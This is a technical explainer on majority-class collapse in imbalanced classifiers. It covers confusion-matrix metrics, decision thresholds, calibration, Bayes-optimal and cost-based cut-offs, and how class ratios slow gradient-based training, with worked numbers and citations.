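# Majority-class collapse in deep learning classifiers, and which metrics reveal it

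## Class ratios, thresholds and what it means for a classifier to collapse

A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes, such as scans with and without a tumour, or fraudulent and honest payments. In many of these tasks, the class people want to find is the rare one. Practitioners call it the positive class and the common one the negative class. A neural network trained on such imbalanced data often ends up labelling all or nearly all cases negative, which is called majority-class collapse. This is easy to overlook because a classifier that finds no positives can still score well on some common metrics.

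A data set with 100 positives and 1,700 negatives has 17 negatives for every positive, a class ratio of 1:17. Its prevalence, the share of cases that are positive, is 100 out of 1,800, or 5.6%. A ratio of 1:k gives a prevalence of 1/(1+k), not 1/k. If the number of negatives rises to 12,700 and the number of positives stays at 100, the ratio becomes 1:127 and the prevalence drops to 0.78%.

A rule that labels every case negative is right on 1,700 of the 1,800 cases in the smaller set (94.4%) and 12,700 of the 12,800 in the larger set (99.2%). These percentages are the rule's accuracy, the share of cases it labels correctly. For this rule, accuracy equals one minus the prevalence, so it rises as positives get rarer, even though the rule finds none of them. Johnson and Khoshgoftaar (2019), in *Survey on deep learning with class imbalance*, make the same point with 1% positives and 99% accuracy,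 and warn that in extreme cases a learning algorithm may ignore the rare class altogether.

The class ratio matters, but it is probably not the main factor. Johnson and Khoshgoftaar consider the absolute number of positives more important, because 1% of a million cases still leaves 10,000 positives to learn from. They also cite experiments by Japkowicz on artificial data, in which no level of imbalance hurt performance on simple problems (those where a straight line separates the classes), while harder problems were more affected.

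### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Suppose a more useful classifier finds 60 of the 100 positives and raises a false alarm on 10% of the negatives. At 1:17 its results fall into four cells, which together form the confusion matrix:

| | Actually positive | Actually negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Called positive** | 60 true positives (TP) | 170 false positives (FP) |
| **Called negative** | 40 false negatives (FN) | 1,530 true negatives (TN) |

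The basic rates are ratios of these counts:

- Recall is the share of positives that the classifier calls positive: TP/(TP + FN) = 60/100 = 60%. Other names for it are true positive rate and sensitivity.
- The false positive rate is the share of negatives that it calls positive: FP/(FP + TN) = 170/1,700 = 10%.
- Precision is the share of its positive calls that are correct: TP/(TP + FP) = 60/230 = 26%.
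- Prevalence is a property of the data alone: (TP + FN) divided by all cases, here 5.6%.

This classifier's accuracy is 1,590/1,800, or 88.3%. That is six points *below* the rule that always answers "negative".

At 1:127 the same behaviour gives a different picture. Recall is still 60% and the false positive rate is still 10%, since each of them uses only one column of the table. But 10% of 12,700 negatives is 1,270 false alarms, and precision falls to 60/1,330, or 4.5%. The relation for any ratio 1:k is

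$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{recall} + k \times \text{false positive rate}}.$$

A fully collapsed classifier puts no examples in the top row of the table. Its recall and false positive rate are therefore both zero, and its precision is 0/0, which is undefined. Some papers leave the precision blank and others report it as zero.

### How a network gets from an input to a label

The layers of a neural network turn an input into a list of numbers, the features. The output layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias. The sum is the logit, written z, and it can be any number. The logistic function then squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

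$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

A logit of 0 becomes p = 0.5, a logit of −2 becomes 0.12 and a logit of −4 becomes 0.02. p is the network's estimate of the probability that the case is positive, and is also the case's score.

To turn a score into a label, a classifier applies a threshold, usually 0.5 by default, and counts cases above it as positive. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a page in the documentation of the widely used Python library scikit-learn, describes a hard-coded default that labels a case positive if its probability exceeds 0.5, or if the classifier's raw decision score exceeds 0. The two rules agree for a network with a logistic output, because a logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5.

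Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad the current outputs are. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for two classes, assigns −ln p to each positive case and −ln(1 − p) to each negative case, where p is the score, and averages these values over all cases. For a positive case, the loss is 0.11 at a score of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.01. Confident mistakes therefore produce large losses. Berzal (2025) explains in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* that this pushes the network towards well-calibrated probabilities, which match how often the event happens.

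To see why, suppose that a group of cases look identical to the network and that a share q of them is positive. If they all get the score p, the average loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Setting the slope to zero gives p = q. So if 30 out of 100 look-alike cases are positive, the loss is lowest when all 100 get a score of 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 then classifies all 100 as negative. This can happen even when training has worked correctly, because the loss does not depend on the threshold.

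A cut-off of 0.5 is optimal when the probabilities are correct and every mistake is equally serious, as *LxCIM* (Brogueira and Figueiredo, 2025), a paper on evaluation metrics, notes. The scikit-learn page gives the standard counterexample of a tumour detector, where a much lower threshold makes sense because missing a cancer is far worse than ordering an unnecessary follow-up test. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* also lists class imbalance as a reason in its own right to avoid 0.5. Strictly speaking, imbalance matters here because scores are lower when positives are rare, which becomes a problem when missing a positive is worse than raising a false alarm, as it usually is with rare positives.

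### Metrics that judge labels and metrics that judge the ranking

Accuracy, recall, false positive rate and precision all need labels, so they describe a classifier at one particular threshold. Two popular summaries work the same way. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean. MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is the correlation between the true labels and the predicted ones, with 0 for no skill. (Some software rescales it: in the teaching tool of Brown and Chicco (2024), in *Interactive Classification Metrics*, no skill is 0.5.)

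Other metrics depend only on how the scores rank the cases. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, so 0.5 means ranking no better than chance and 1 means perfect separation. PR-AUC summarises the precision of positive predictions across all levels of recall as the threshold falls.

Halving every score leaves ROC-AUC and PR-AUC unchanged because the order of the cases stays the same. Brogueira and Figueiredo list this invariance to order-preserving changes as a defining property of rank-based metrics. After halving, however, no score can exceed 0.5, so at the default threshold the classifier labels nothing positive and its recall is zero. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, state that the relative order of the scores does not by itself determine precision, recall or F1. In an insurance example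 from the scikit-learn documentation, tuning moves a trained model's threshold from 0.5 to about 0.02, which changes the predicted labels but not the ROC or precision-recall curves.

Other metrics measure the quality of the predicted probabilities themselves. The best known is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better.

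### Three different failures

A classifier that labels everything negative may have either of two quite different faults. Here are invented scores for ten cases, two positive and eight negative, from two classifiers:

| | Scores of the positives | Scores of the negatives |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision collapse** | 0.31, 0.22 | 0.24, 0.12, 0.09, 0.07, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 |
| **Ranking failure** | 0.10, 0.07 | 0.14, 0.12, 0.11, 0.09, 0.08, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 |

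At a threshold of 0.5, both classifiers label all ten cases negative, so they have the same accuracy, 80%, and the same recall, zero.

In decision collapse, the scores rank positives above negatives better than chance, but almost no scores pass the threshold. In the upper row, the positive has the higher score in 15 of the 16 positive-negative pairs, which gives a ROC-AUC of 0.94. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 fixes the collapse, because the classifier then finds both positives with one false positive.

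In ranking failure, the scores barely separate the classes. In the lower row, the positive outscores the negative in 8 of the 16 pairings, a ROC-AUC of 0.5. Lowering the threshold produces positive calls, but to catch both positives the classifier has to flag seven of the ten cases, five of them false alarms. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the network needs better features, and perhaps more or better data.

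A chest X-ray classifier shows decision collapse on a real task. In *MIRROR*, Nagarajan and Venkatapathy (2026) trained a standard image network to detect 14 findings and tested it on 12,000 images. At the 0.5 threshold, it made no positive predictions for 11 of the 14. For an enlarged heart, present in 2.7% of the images (about 1:36), it had a ROC-AUC of 0.83 and a recall of zero. It ranked images better than chance for all 14 findings. They conclude that the remedy is a separate threshold for each finding, not a bigger network. That seems right given the ranking, though they had not yet tried it, and their network was weak and trained on only 7,200 small images.

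Models other than neural networks can fail this way too. In *Data Presentation Over Architecture*, Tanna, Solanki and colleagues (2026) ran four tree-based models on loan applications with about 8% defaults, and three of them predicted no defaults. One of the three, XGBoost, had an accuracy of 91.9%, a ROC-AUC of 0.719 and an MCC of zero. *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (2017) had already noted that class frequencies can in effect move the decision threshold, which lowers accuracy without changing the model's ability to discriminate between classes.

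In a control experiment for the X-ray project, Nagarajan and Venkatapathy deliberately produced ranking failure by generating synthetic images in which seven of the labels had no visible trace. ROC-AUC for those seven averaged 0.53, as expected when there is nothing to learn. *Investigating the Effects of Point Source Injection Strategies on KMTNet Real/Bogus Classification* (2025) reports an accidental case from astronomy. It compares ways of building training data for a network that separates real objects in telescope images from spurious detections. With one training set, the ROC-AUC was also 0.53, and adjusting the threshold could not fix the errors. With three others, it was above 0.86, and for one of these a threshold of 0.1 recovered 88% of the real objects.

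Many classifiers have a mix of the two faults. Ahmad and Mehmood (2026), in *The Accuracy Paradox*, predicted which enzyme classes are associated with a given chemical compound. For one class, with 15% positives, the model predicted no positives and had a ROC-AUC of 0.586. They treat this as a threshold problem and recommend tuning. A lower threshold would recover some recall but also produce many false positives, because the model ranks a positive above a negative in only about 59% of pairs.

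Feature collapse happens further inside the network, and its clearest form needs at least two rare classes. With several classes, the network computes one logit per class, each from its own weight vector, and turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose it sorts photographs of leaves into healthy (common), rust (rare) and blight (rare). A working network might give a rusty leaf the probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and a blighted leaf 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. After feature collapse, both leaves get 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. These probabilities still show that the leaf is sick, but not which disease it has, and since rust and blight tie on every photograph, no threshold can separate them. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) used a simplified mathematical model to predict that the weight vectors of the rare classes merge into one once the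 imbalance is large enough. They then observed this effect in trained networks and named it Minority Collapse.

A single rare class has no other rare class to merge with. The corresponding fault is that the positives' features overlap with the negatives'. The output layer then receives nearly the same inputs for both and gives them nearly the same scores, so someone looking only at the scores sees a ranking failure.

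### One word for all of them

Papers use "collapse" for each of these faults, often without saying which they mean. Tanna and colleagues mean decision collapse when they write that a classifier "collapses to the majority class". Ahmad and Mehmood's "decision boundary collapse" is the enzyme case that comes close to ranking failure, and Fang and colleagues mean merging weight vectors. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) formally define a model as collapsed on a test set if it predicts no positives or no negatives there. This definition is precise and easy to check, but it depends only on predicted labels, so both classifiers in the table of invented scores would meet it. Collapse in this sense can also have causes other than imbalance. Their models collapsed after training on a language model's numerical encodings of table rows, while models with the same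 settings did not collapse when trained on the raw tables.

"Neural collapse", despite its similar name, is close to ideal for a classifier. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the features of each class shrinking to a single point late in training, while the points of different classes move as far apart as they can. It happens on balanced data, and class imbalance generally distorts it.

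## Why a well-trained classifier can still call almost everything negative

When positives are rare, labelling nearly every case negative can produce the fewest mistakes. When it does, even a classifier whose probabilities are exactly right will label nearly every case negative if its threshold is 0.5.

### How strong the evidence has to be

Suppose a shadow appears on 60% of scans with a tumour and 10% of scans without one. Among 100 scans of each kind, 70 show the shadow and 60 of those have a tumour, so it makes sense to call all 70 positive. At a ratio of 1:17, with 100 tumour scans and 1,700 others, the shadow appears on 60 scans with a tumour and 170 without. Calling all 230 positive produces 170 errors, while calling them all negative produces only 60. The shadow is as informative as before, because it is still six times as common among positives, but there are now 17 times as many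 negatives, which outweighs that difference.

Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating odds on evidence, turns this into a general rule. If x stands for everything the classifier observes about a case, then

$$\frac{P(\text{positive} \mid x)}{P(\text{negative} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{positive})}{p(x \mid \text{negative})} \times \frac{1}{k}.$$

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more likely the observation is for a positive than for a negative. The second is the odds that the case is positive before observing x. To make the fewest errors, a classifier should pick the more probable class for every x. It should therefore call a case positive only if the likelihood ratio exceeds k, which is 17 when the ratio of positives to negatives is 1:17 and 127 when it is 1:127.

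The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) derives the same rule, starting from a count. To guess a sea snail's sex from the number of rings on its shell, one picks the sex that is more common among snails with that number of rings.

A threshold of 0.5 on correct probabilities gives the same rule, since a probability above 0.5 means odds above 1. So anyone who trains a network on one positive for every 17 negatives and keeps the default threshold is requiring evidence that favors the positive class by more than 17 to 1, usually without having chosen that number.

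### The ideal scorer

The number of positives that can meet this requirement depends on how far apart the classes are. Suppose an ideal scorer, a classifier that always gives the correct probability, reduces each case to one number x. Among negatives, x is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and among positives it has the same distribution shifted to the right by a distance d.

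*On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives a formula for the ROC-AUC when each class's scores follow a normal curve. If the two curves have equal width, the ROC-AUC is Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between their means in standard deviations and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. A distance of 1.466 gives a ROC-AUC of 0.85. This holds at every class ratio, because the ratio does not appear in the formula.

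The likelihood ratio for these curves is e raised to the power dx − d²/2. Dividing by k and taking the logarithm gives the logit:

$$z = dx - \frac{d^2}{2} - \ln k.$$

The class ratio changes only the constant. Compared with balanced data, every logit is 2.8 lower at 1:17 and 4.8 lower at 1:127, and the order of the cases stays the same. The score exceeds 0.5 when the logit exceeds 0, that is, when x is above d/2 + (ln k)/d. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021), which uses the same model, gives the matching cut-off for any probability threshold. The shares of the two curves above the cut-off are

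$$\text{recall} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2} - \frac{\ln k}{d}\right), \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{2} - \frac{\ln k}{d}\right).$$

For the ideal scorer with a ROC-AUC of 0.85, this gives:

| Class ratio | Score of a positive at the centre of its curve | Recall at 0.5 | False positive rate at 0.5 | Precision at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.75 | 77% | 23% | 77% |
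| 1:17 | 0.15 | 11.5% | 0.38% | 64% |
| 1:127 | 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.003% | 60% |

With one positive for every 127 negatives, the ideal scorer finds only one in 200 positives. Its rare positive calls are still right more often than not, because its probabilities are correct and it calls a case positive only when the probability is above 0.5.

Recall drops quickly even at mild imbalance. It falls to 50% when ln k equals d²/2, which for this scorer is at a ratio of about 1:3. Better separation raises recall, but less than one might expect. With a ROC-AUC of 0.95 (d = 2.326), recall at the 0.5 threshold is 48% at 1:17 and 18% at 1:127. A classifier can therefore label almost everything negative at this threshold without any fault in its training.

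Simulations and patient data support this. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) simulated patients of whom 1% had the outcome. The true probabilities had a ROC-AUC of about 0.75. They fitted logistic regression, which works like a neural network with only an output layer. Without imbalance correction, the predicted risks were about right on average, but the median recall at a threshold of 0.5 was 0%.

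They also predicted which ovarian tumours were malignant. About 21% of the test cases were malignant, and the ROC-AUC was 0.79 to 0.80. At the 0.5 threshold, standard logistic regression had a recall of 31% and a false positive rate of 4%. The ideal-scorer formulas give 30% and 4% for a ROC-AUC of 0.80 and the same prevalence. That is close, given that the formulas assume two perfect normal curves, and it suggests that the threshold and the limited predictors caused most of the missed malignancies.

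### The lowest achievable error falls as positives get rarer

In *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification*, Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué (2026) use the same two-curve model to sort class ratios into regimes from "normal" to "catastrophic". They state that the Bayes risk, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve, grows steadily with imbalance.

A rule that always predicts negative has an error rate equal to the prevalence of positives, so the best possible rule can't have a higher one. With k negatives per positive, that limit falls towards zero as k grows. The ideal scorer's lowest error rate is 23.2% at 1:1, 5.28% at 1:17 and 0.780% at 1:127. The last two are just below the prevalences, 5.56% and 0.781%. In the data set with 100 positives and 1,700 negatives, the ideal scorer makes about 95 errors and the always-negative rule makes 100.

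The paper's own definition of the Bayes risk implies the same ceiling, and the paper later states that the risk approaches the prevalence at high imbalance. The claim would hold for the balanced error, which is the unweighted average of the error rates on positives and on negatives. For the ideal scorer, the balanced error rises from 23% at 1:1 to 44% at 1:17 and almost 50% at 1:127.

They make a related slip with their "catastrophic" threshold, beyond which they say every case gets the majority label. Leaving aside an adjustment for sample size, their formula for the threshold is k = e^(d²/2), which is the ratio at which recall falls to 50%, not to zero. In their table of theoretical values, average recall in the catastrophic regime is between 24% and 34%.

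### Setting the threshold from costs

If a miss and a false alarm are not equally bad, the threshold should move, and Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the formula. Suppose correct decisions cost nothing and a case has probability p of being positive. Calling it positive has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Calling it negative has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. The two are equal at

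$$t = \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm} + \text{cost of a miss}},$$

and the classifier should call a case positive when p is above t. Equal costs give t = 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, t is 0.1. van den Goorbergh and colleagues describe this threshold as accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one.

With 100 positives and 1,700 negatives, the ideal scorer compares as follows, counting each false alarm as one unit of cost and each miss as nine:

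| Decision rule | Positives found | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always negative | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 11.5 | 6.5 | 803 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 62 | 207 | 551 |

The formula for t doesn't include the class ratio, but the ratio still affects the result. At 1:127, with a miss still counted as nine times as bad as a false alarm and the threshold still at 0.1, the classifier finds only 14 of 100 positives and raises 71 false alarms. If that is too few positives for the people using the classifier, either they consider a miss more than nine times as bad, or they need better features.

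A common shortcut is to set the threshold equal to the prevalence. The ideal scorer then has a recall of 77% and a false positive rate of 23% at every class ratio 1:k. Using this threshold means treating a miss as k times as bad as a false alarm. At 1:127, it produces about 2,900 false alarms for every 77 positives found, which may or may not be a good trade.

Costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 and refusing an honest one costs $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving an honest one earns 2% of the payment. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. In both cases it refuses many payments that are probably honest. Elkan advises training on the data as they are and applying the costs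 afterwards, when turning probabilities into decisions.

### Whether this counts as bias

Many papers describe the preference for negatives as a bias that needs correcting. *Addressing Class Imbalance in Low Birth Weight Prediction*, for example, attributes it to maximum likelihood, the usual way of fitting logistic regression, on the mistaken grounds that this method minimises overall classification error rather than cross-entropy.

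The statistics blog post *Horses or Zebras?* (2025) argues that predicting almost no positives "is exactly what should happen" when positives are rare. It gives two good reasons to override the model. Misses may do more harm than false alarms, or positives may be more common where the model will be used than in the training data.

The second reason also applies in reverse. Researchers often develop medical tests on equal numbers of sick and healthy people, then use them where the disease is rare. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives the threshold that corrects for this change. For a classifier trained on balanced data and used where there are k negatives for each positive, the threshold is k/(1+k), or 0.94 at 1:17 and 0.99 at 1:127. This threshold again minimizes the total number of errors, so it would be different if one kind of error were worse than the other.

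Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2025), in *Analyzing decision tree bias towards the minority class*, argue that much of the evidence for bias towards the majority class comes from judging classifiers at a threshold of 0.5. They point to a simulated rare event with an average probability of 0.22%. None of the million simulated cases had a probability above 6%, so even a perfect model would label all of them negative at that threshold. They similarly object that an earlier study called the probabilities for rare-class cases unreliable after showing that they were small, but not that they were too small.

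Logistic regression has a known bias against the rare class in small samples, but Phelps and colleagues calculate that it is minor. With 500 cases and 2% positives, a probability that should be 0.5 comes out as 0.488. By the same formula, the bias is about a tenth as large in both running data sets, which have 100 positives each. Phelps and colleagues also show that decision trees grown until they separate the training classes perfectly can be biased towards the rare class.

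Their argument does not apply to every classifier. Elkan notes that C4.5, a standard decision-tree method, often prunes its tree to a single node when positives are rare. Such a tree gives every case the same score, so no threshold can separate positives from negatives.

Correct probabilities can also look biased when the test data has a different class ratio from the data the model learned from. McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026), in *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*, studied TabPFN-2.5, a network that reads a table of labelled examples and predicts labels for new rows without further training. They tested it only on sets with equal numbers of both classes, and describe it as biased towards the majority class when the labelled examples are imbalanced. If 10% of those examples are positive, a row correctly scored 0.1 at that ratio has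 a 50% chance of being positive in a balanced test set, so even perfect scores would look far too low.

Moving the threshold to the prevalence raised accuracy on whichever class did worse from 0.446 to 0.729, averaged over 11 data sets. This fits the threshold explanation, but the threshold does not explain all of the problem. In one test with only 25 examples, ROC-AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, was also clearly lower with 10% positives than with balanced classes.

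There is better evidence of real bias when a classifier has many features and few cases. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) analyses linear classifiers, such as the output layer of a network. With enough features, these can fit noise to put every training case on the correct side of the boundary. Fitting noise can shift a few positives more easily than many negatives, so the training positives are shifted further. New cases don't get this shift, and many positives fall on the wrong side. Lyu and colleagues observed the training part of this pattern, with logits piled up at the edge of the boundary zone, in classifiers fitted to features from pretrained image and text networks.

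They also prove that this can cause complete collapse. In their model, the number of features grows while positives get rarer and the classes move further apart. For some combinations of growth rates, a standard linear classifier ends up missing nearly all positives and mislabelling almost no negatives. The rarity of positives does not justify these misses, because the minimum-error rule would find nearly all positives under the same conditions. It can do so because the distance between the classes grows much faster than ln k.

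In their model, the remedy is still to shift the decision boundary, which changes only the constant in the logit and leaves the ranking unchanged. This is also decision collapse, but the scores are wrong. Recall at a threshold of 0.5 can't distinguish it from an ideal scorer that labels no cases positive. The difference shows up when the scores are checked on new cases with the same class ratio as the training data. If far more than 5% of the cases with scores near 0.05 turn out to be positive, the classifier is underestimating their probability of being positive.

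## How the class ratio changes the training signal

The class ratio also affects how long a network takes to learn correct probabilities. When positives are rare, the network first learns to give every case a low score, then more slowly learns which cases should score higher. If training stops between these stages, the network ranks cases poorly, which more training might have fixed.

### The pull of a single case

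Gradient descent, the basic way to train a network, computes the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each weight) and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The size of the step is the size of the slope times a fixed number called the learning rate.

For a case with logit z, score p and label y (1 for a positive, 0 for a negative), cross-entropy is −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is (p − y)/(p(1 − p)), and the slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p). The chain rule multiplies the two:

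$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \frac{p-y}{p(1-p)} \times p(1-p) = p - y.$$

Each case therefore pushes its own logit in proportion to its error. For a positive with a score of 0.1, the slope of the loss is −0.9, so a training step pushes the logit up strongly. For a negative with the same score, the slope is 0.1, so the step pushes the logit down slightly.

An untrained network often gives scores near 0.5. Each case then adds a pull of about 0.5 to the training signal, upwards for positives and downwards for negatives. With 100 positives and 1,700 negatives, the positives pull up by 50 and the negatives pull down by 850, so the negatives supply 94.4% of the total pull. With the same 100 positives and 12,700 negatives, the negatives supply 99.2%.

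### The bias settles first

The bias adds the same amount to every logit, so its gradient is the average of p − y over all cases. If all cases have the same score p, this average is p − π, where π stands for the prevalence. Training lowers the bias until p equals π. The logit is then ln(π/(1 − π)), or −ln k, which is −2.83 at 1:17 and −4.84 at 1:127. (Some practitioners set the bias to this value before training, which skips this phase.)

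When the network predicts the prevalence π for every case, the gradients from the two classes cancel. Each positive contributes a gradient of size 1 − π on the logit, and each negative contributes one of size π in the opposite direction. With 100 positives and 1,700 negatives, the totals are 100 × 0.944 and 1,700 × 0.0556, both about 94.4. The network has learned only the prevalence. Because every case gets the same score, the ROC-AUC is 0.5, and at the default threshold every case is classified as negative.

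The gradient for the weight of a feature x is the average of (p − y)x. Suppose x averages 2 among positives and 1 among negatives. Its weight should rise, because higher values indicate a positive. But with 100 positives and 1,700 negatives (1:17), all scored at 0.5, the gradient is (850 × 1 − 50 × 2)/1,800, or 0.42, and a positive gradient makes the weight fall. The first training steps therefore lower both this weight and the bias, which pushes all the scores down.

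Once every score equals π, the same average simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = -\pi(1-\pi)\,(m_1 - m_0),$$

where m₁ and m₀ are the feature's averages among positives and negatives. Now the weight moves the right way, but the factor π(1 − π) makes the signal weak:

| Class ratio | Negatives' share of the pull at p = 0.5 | Bias at which the pulls balance | π(1 − π) | Feature signal compared with 1:1 |
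|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | same |
| 1:17 | 94.4% | −2.83 | 0.052 | 4.8 times weaker |
| 1:127 | 99.2% | −4.84 | 0.0078 | 32 times weaker |

### A shallower valley with the same lowest point

The class ratio changes only the constant in the ideal scorer's logit, so the best weight for x is 1.466 at every ratio. A weak gradient therefore matters, because the weight still has just as far to move.

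The curvature, the rate at which the slope changes as the weight moves, shrinks along with the gradient. The second derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the logit is p(1 − p). If a feature is measured from its overall average and every score equals π, the curvature along its weight is π(1 − π) times the feature's variance. The loss surface becomes shallower, but its minimum stays in the same place. Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature, which would cancel the factor π(1 − π) they share and give steps of similar length at every class ratio. Plain gradient descent doesn't divide by the curvature, so its steps shrink with the gradient.

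If a feature has variance 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and the curvature stays constant, each step removes a fraction 0.1 × π(1 − π) of the remaining distance to the best weight. As a rough estimate, covering 90% of the distance then takes about 90 steps at a class ratio of 1:1, 440 at 1:17 and 3,000 at 1:127.

The loss curve gives little warning of this. A constant predictor that always answers with the prevalence has a cross-entropy of −π ln π − (1 − π) ln(1 − π), measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The ideal scorer does better, but at 1:127 the gap is tiny:

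| Class ratio | Loss with all scores at 0.5 | Loss of the constant predictor | Loss of the ideal scorer (ROC-AUC 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.48 |
| 1:17 | 0.693 | 0.215 | 0.16 |
| 1:127 | 0.693 | 0.046 | 0.038 |

At a class ratio of 1:127, adjusting the bias alone reduces the loss from 0.693 to 0.046, which is 99% of the total improvement the ideal scorer achieves. At 1:17, the share is still 90%. The loss curve falls steeply and then flattens, so someone watching it could easily conclude that training had finished when the network had not yet learned to rank anything. Comparing the loss with that of the constant predictor is a simple way to check.

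### Batches without a single positive

Most people train with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of cases. At a ratio of 1 positive to 17 negatives, a batch of 32 contains 1.8 positives on average, and the probability that it contains none is (17/18)³², or 16%. At 1:127, the average falls to 0.25 and the probability of no positives rises to (127/128)³², or 78%. Even a batch of 256 has no positives 13% of the time at that ratio.

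A batch without positives pushes every score down and carries no information about how positives differ from negatives. Such batches make training noisier but don't change the average direction of the updates, because the rarer batches with a positive push scores up by a larger amount. For example, when all scores equal the prevalence at a class ratio of 1:127, the gradient of the bias term is 1/128 in a batch with no positives and 1/128 − 1/32, or −3/128, in a batch of 32 with one positive.

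Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, found the same slow progress on rare classes when they computed every gradient from the full training set, so small batches are not the root cause of the slowdown.

The effect of extra negatives also depends on whether one counts steps or epochs, which are full passes through the training data. Adding 11,000 negatives to the smaller data set makes each step's feature signal 6.8 times weaker, but with batches of 32 an epoch then has 400 steps instead of 56. These effects roughly cancel, so an epoch moves the feature weights about as far as before. The network sees each positive once per epoch either way. The extra negatives add computing time, and they slow learning if one fixes the number of steps or computes one full-batch gradient per epoch.

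### When a step for one class is a step against the other

Anand, Mehrotra and colleagues explained why training on imbalanced classes starts slowly in *An Improved Algorithm for Neural Network Classification of Imbalanced Training Sets* (1991; journal version 1993). They computed a separate gradient for each class in a network with one hidden layer and inputs that are all above zero. In the first training step, every positive example pushes any given weight in one direction and every negative example pushes it in the other, so the angle between the two class gradients is more than 90°. The expected lengths of the gradients are roughly proportional to the class sizes. When negatives far outnumber positives, the summed gradient therefore points in almost the same direction as the negatives' gradient, and following it increases the error on the positives.

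Their networks minimised squared error, but the argument about directions also applies to cross-entropy, since p − y is below zero for every positive and above zero for every negative. The long stall afterwards carries over less well, because squared error multiplies each case's gradient by p(1 − p), which is close to zero once the scores are low. Cross-entropy has no such factor, so a positive with a very low score still has a gradient of nearly full size.

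In Anand and colleagues' most imbalanced test, 25 positives formed one cluster in a grid and 600 negatives formed the other 24. Standard training converged in all five runs, but took between 19,532 and 43,755 iterations. They then replaced the gradient with a vector that bisects the angle between the two class gradients, so that each step reduces both errors. With this change, training took between 116 and 869 iterations. Since all the standard runs eventually converged, the imbalance in this test delayed learning but did not cause permanent collapse.

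A higher learning rate reduced the number of iterations only up to a point. In one run, raising the rate from 0.01 to 0.055 cut the iterations from 43,755 to 5,416, but at 0.07 they rose to 12,588. At 0.07, the average squared error on the positives was 0.81 after the first step. The target for positives was 0.9, so a network that scored them all at about zero would have this error.

Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, call the early setback the minority initial drop and give a condition for avoiding it. Write g₊ and g₋ for the gradients of the positives' and the negatives' share of the loss. A small step against their sum lowers the positives' loss only if g₊ · (g₊ + g₋) is above zero. If α is the angle between the gradients and C is the length of g₋ divided by the length of g₊, this means

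$$\cos \alpha > -\frac{1}{C}.$$

Early in training, C, the ratio of the negatives' gradient length to the positives', is roughly the class ratio. The positives' loss falls at any angle between the two gradients below 180° when C = 1, but only below 93.4° when C = 17 and below 90.5° when C = 127. At the higher ratios, gradients that conflict more than slightly make the positives' loss rise at first. As the negatives' errors shrink, C falls and the positives' loss can fall at wider angles. Francazi and colleagues conclude that the ratio of gradient lengths governs learning, and that the class ratio matters mainly through its early effect on that ratio. A class that is harder to learn could cause the same imbalance in gradient lengths.

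The experiments that tested this used small photographs, a network with two convolutional layers, and full-batch gradients. With 30,000 animals and 500 vehicles (1:60), recall on the vehicles dropped to zero within the first epoch while recall on the animals went to 1. The average of the two recalls, which is 0.5 for a fully collapsed classifier, took 2,200 steps to reach 0.7 on a balanced test set. In another task, with trucks and cars at 1:7, it took 272 steps. The first task took about eight times as many steps, and the factor π(1 − π) predicts 6.8 times as many. The agreement may be partly luck, because the two tasks differ in more than their class ratio.

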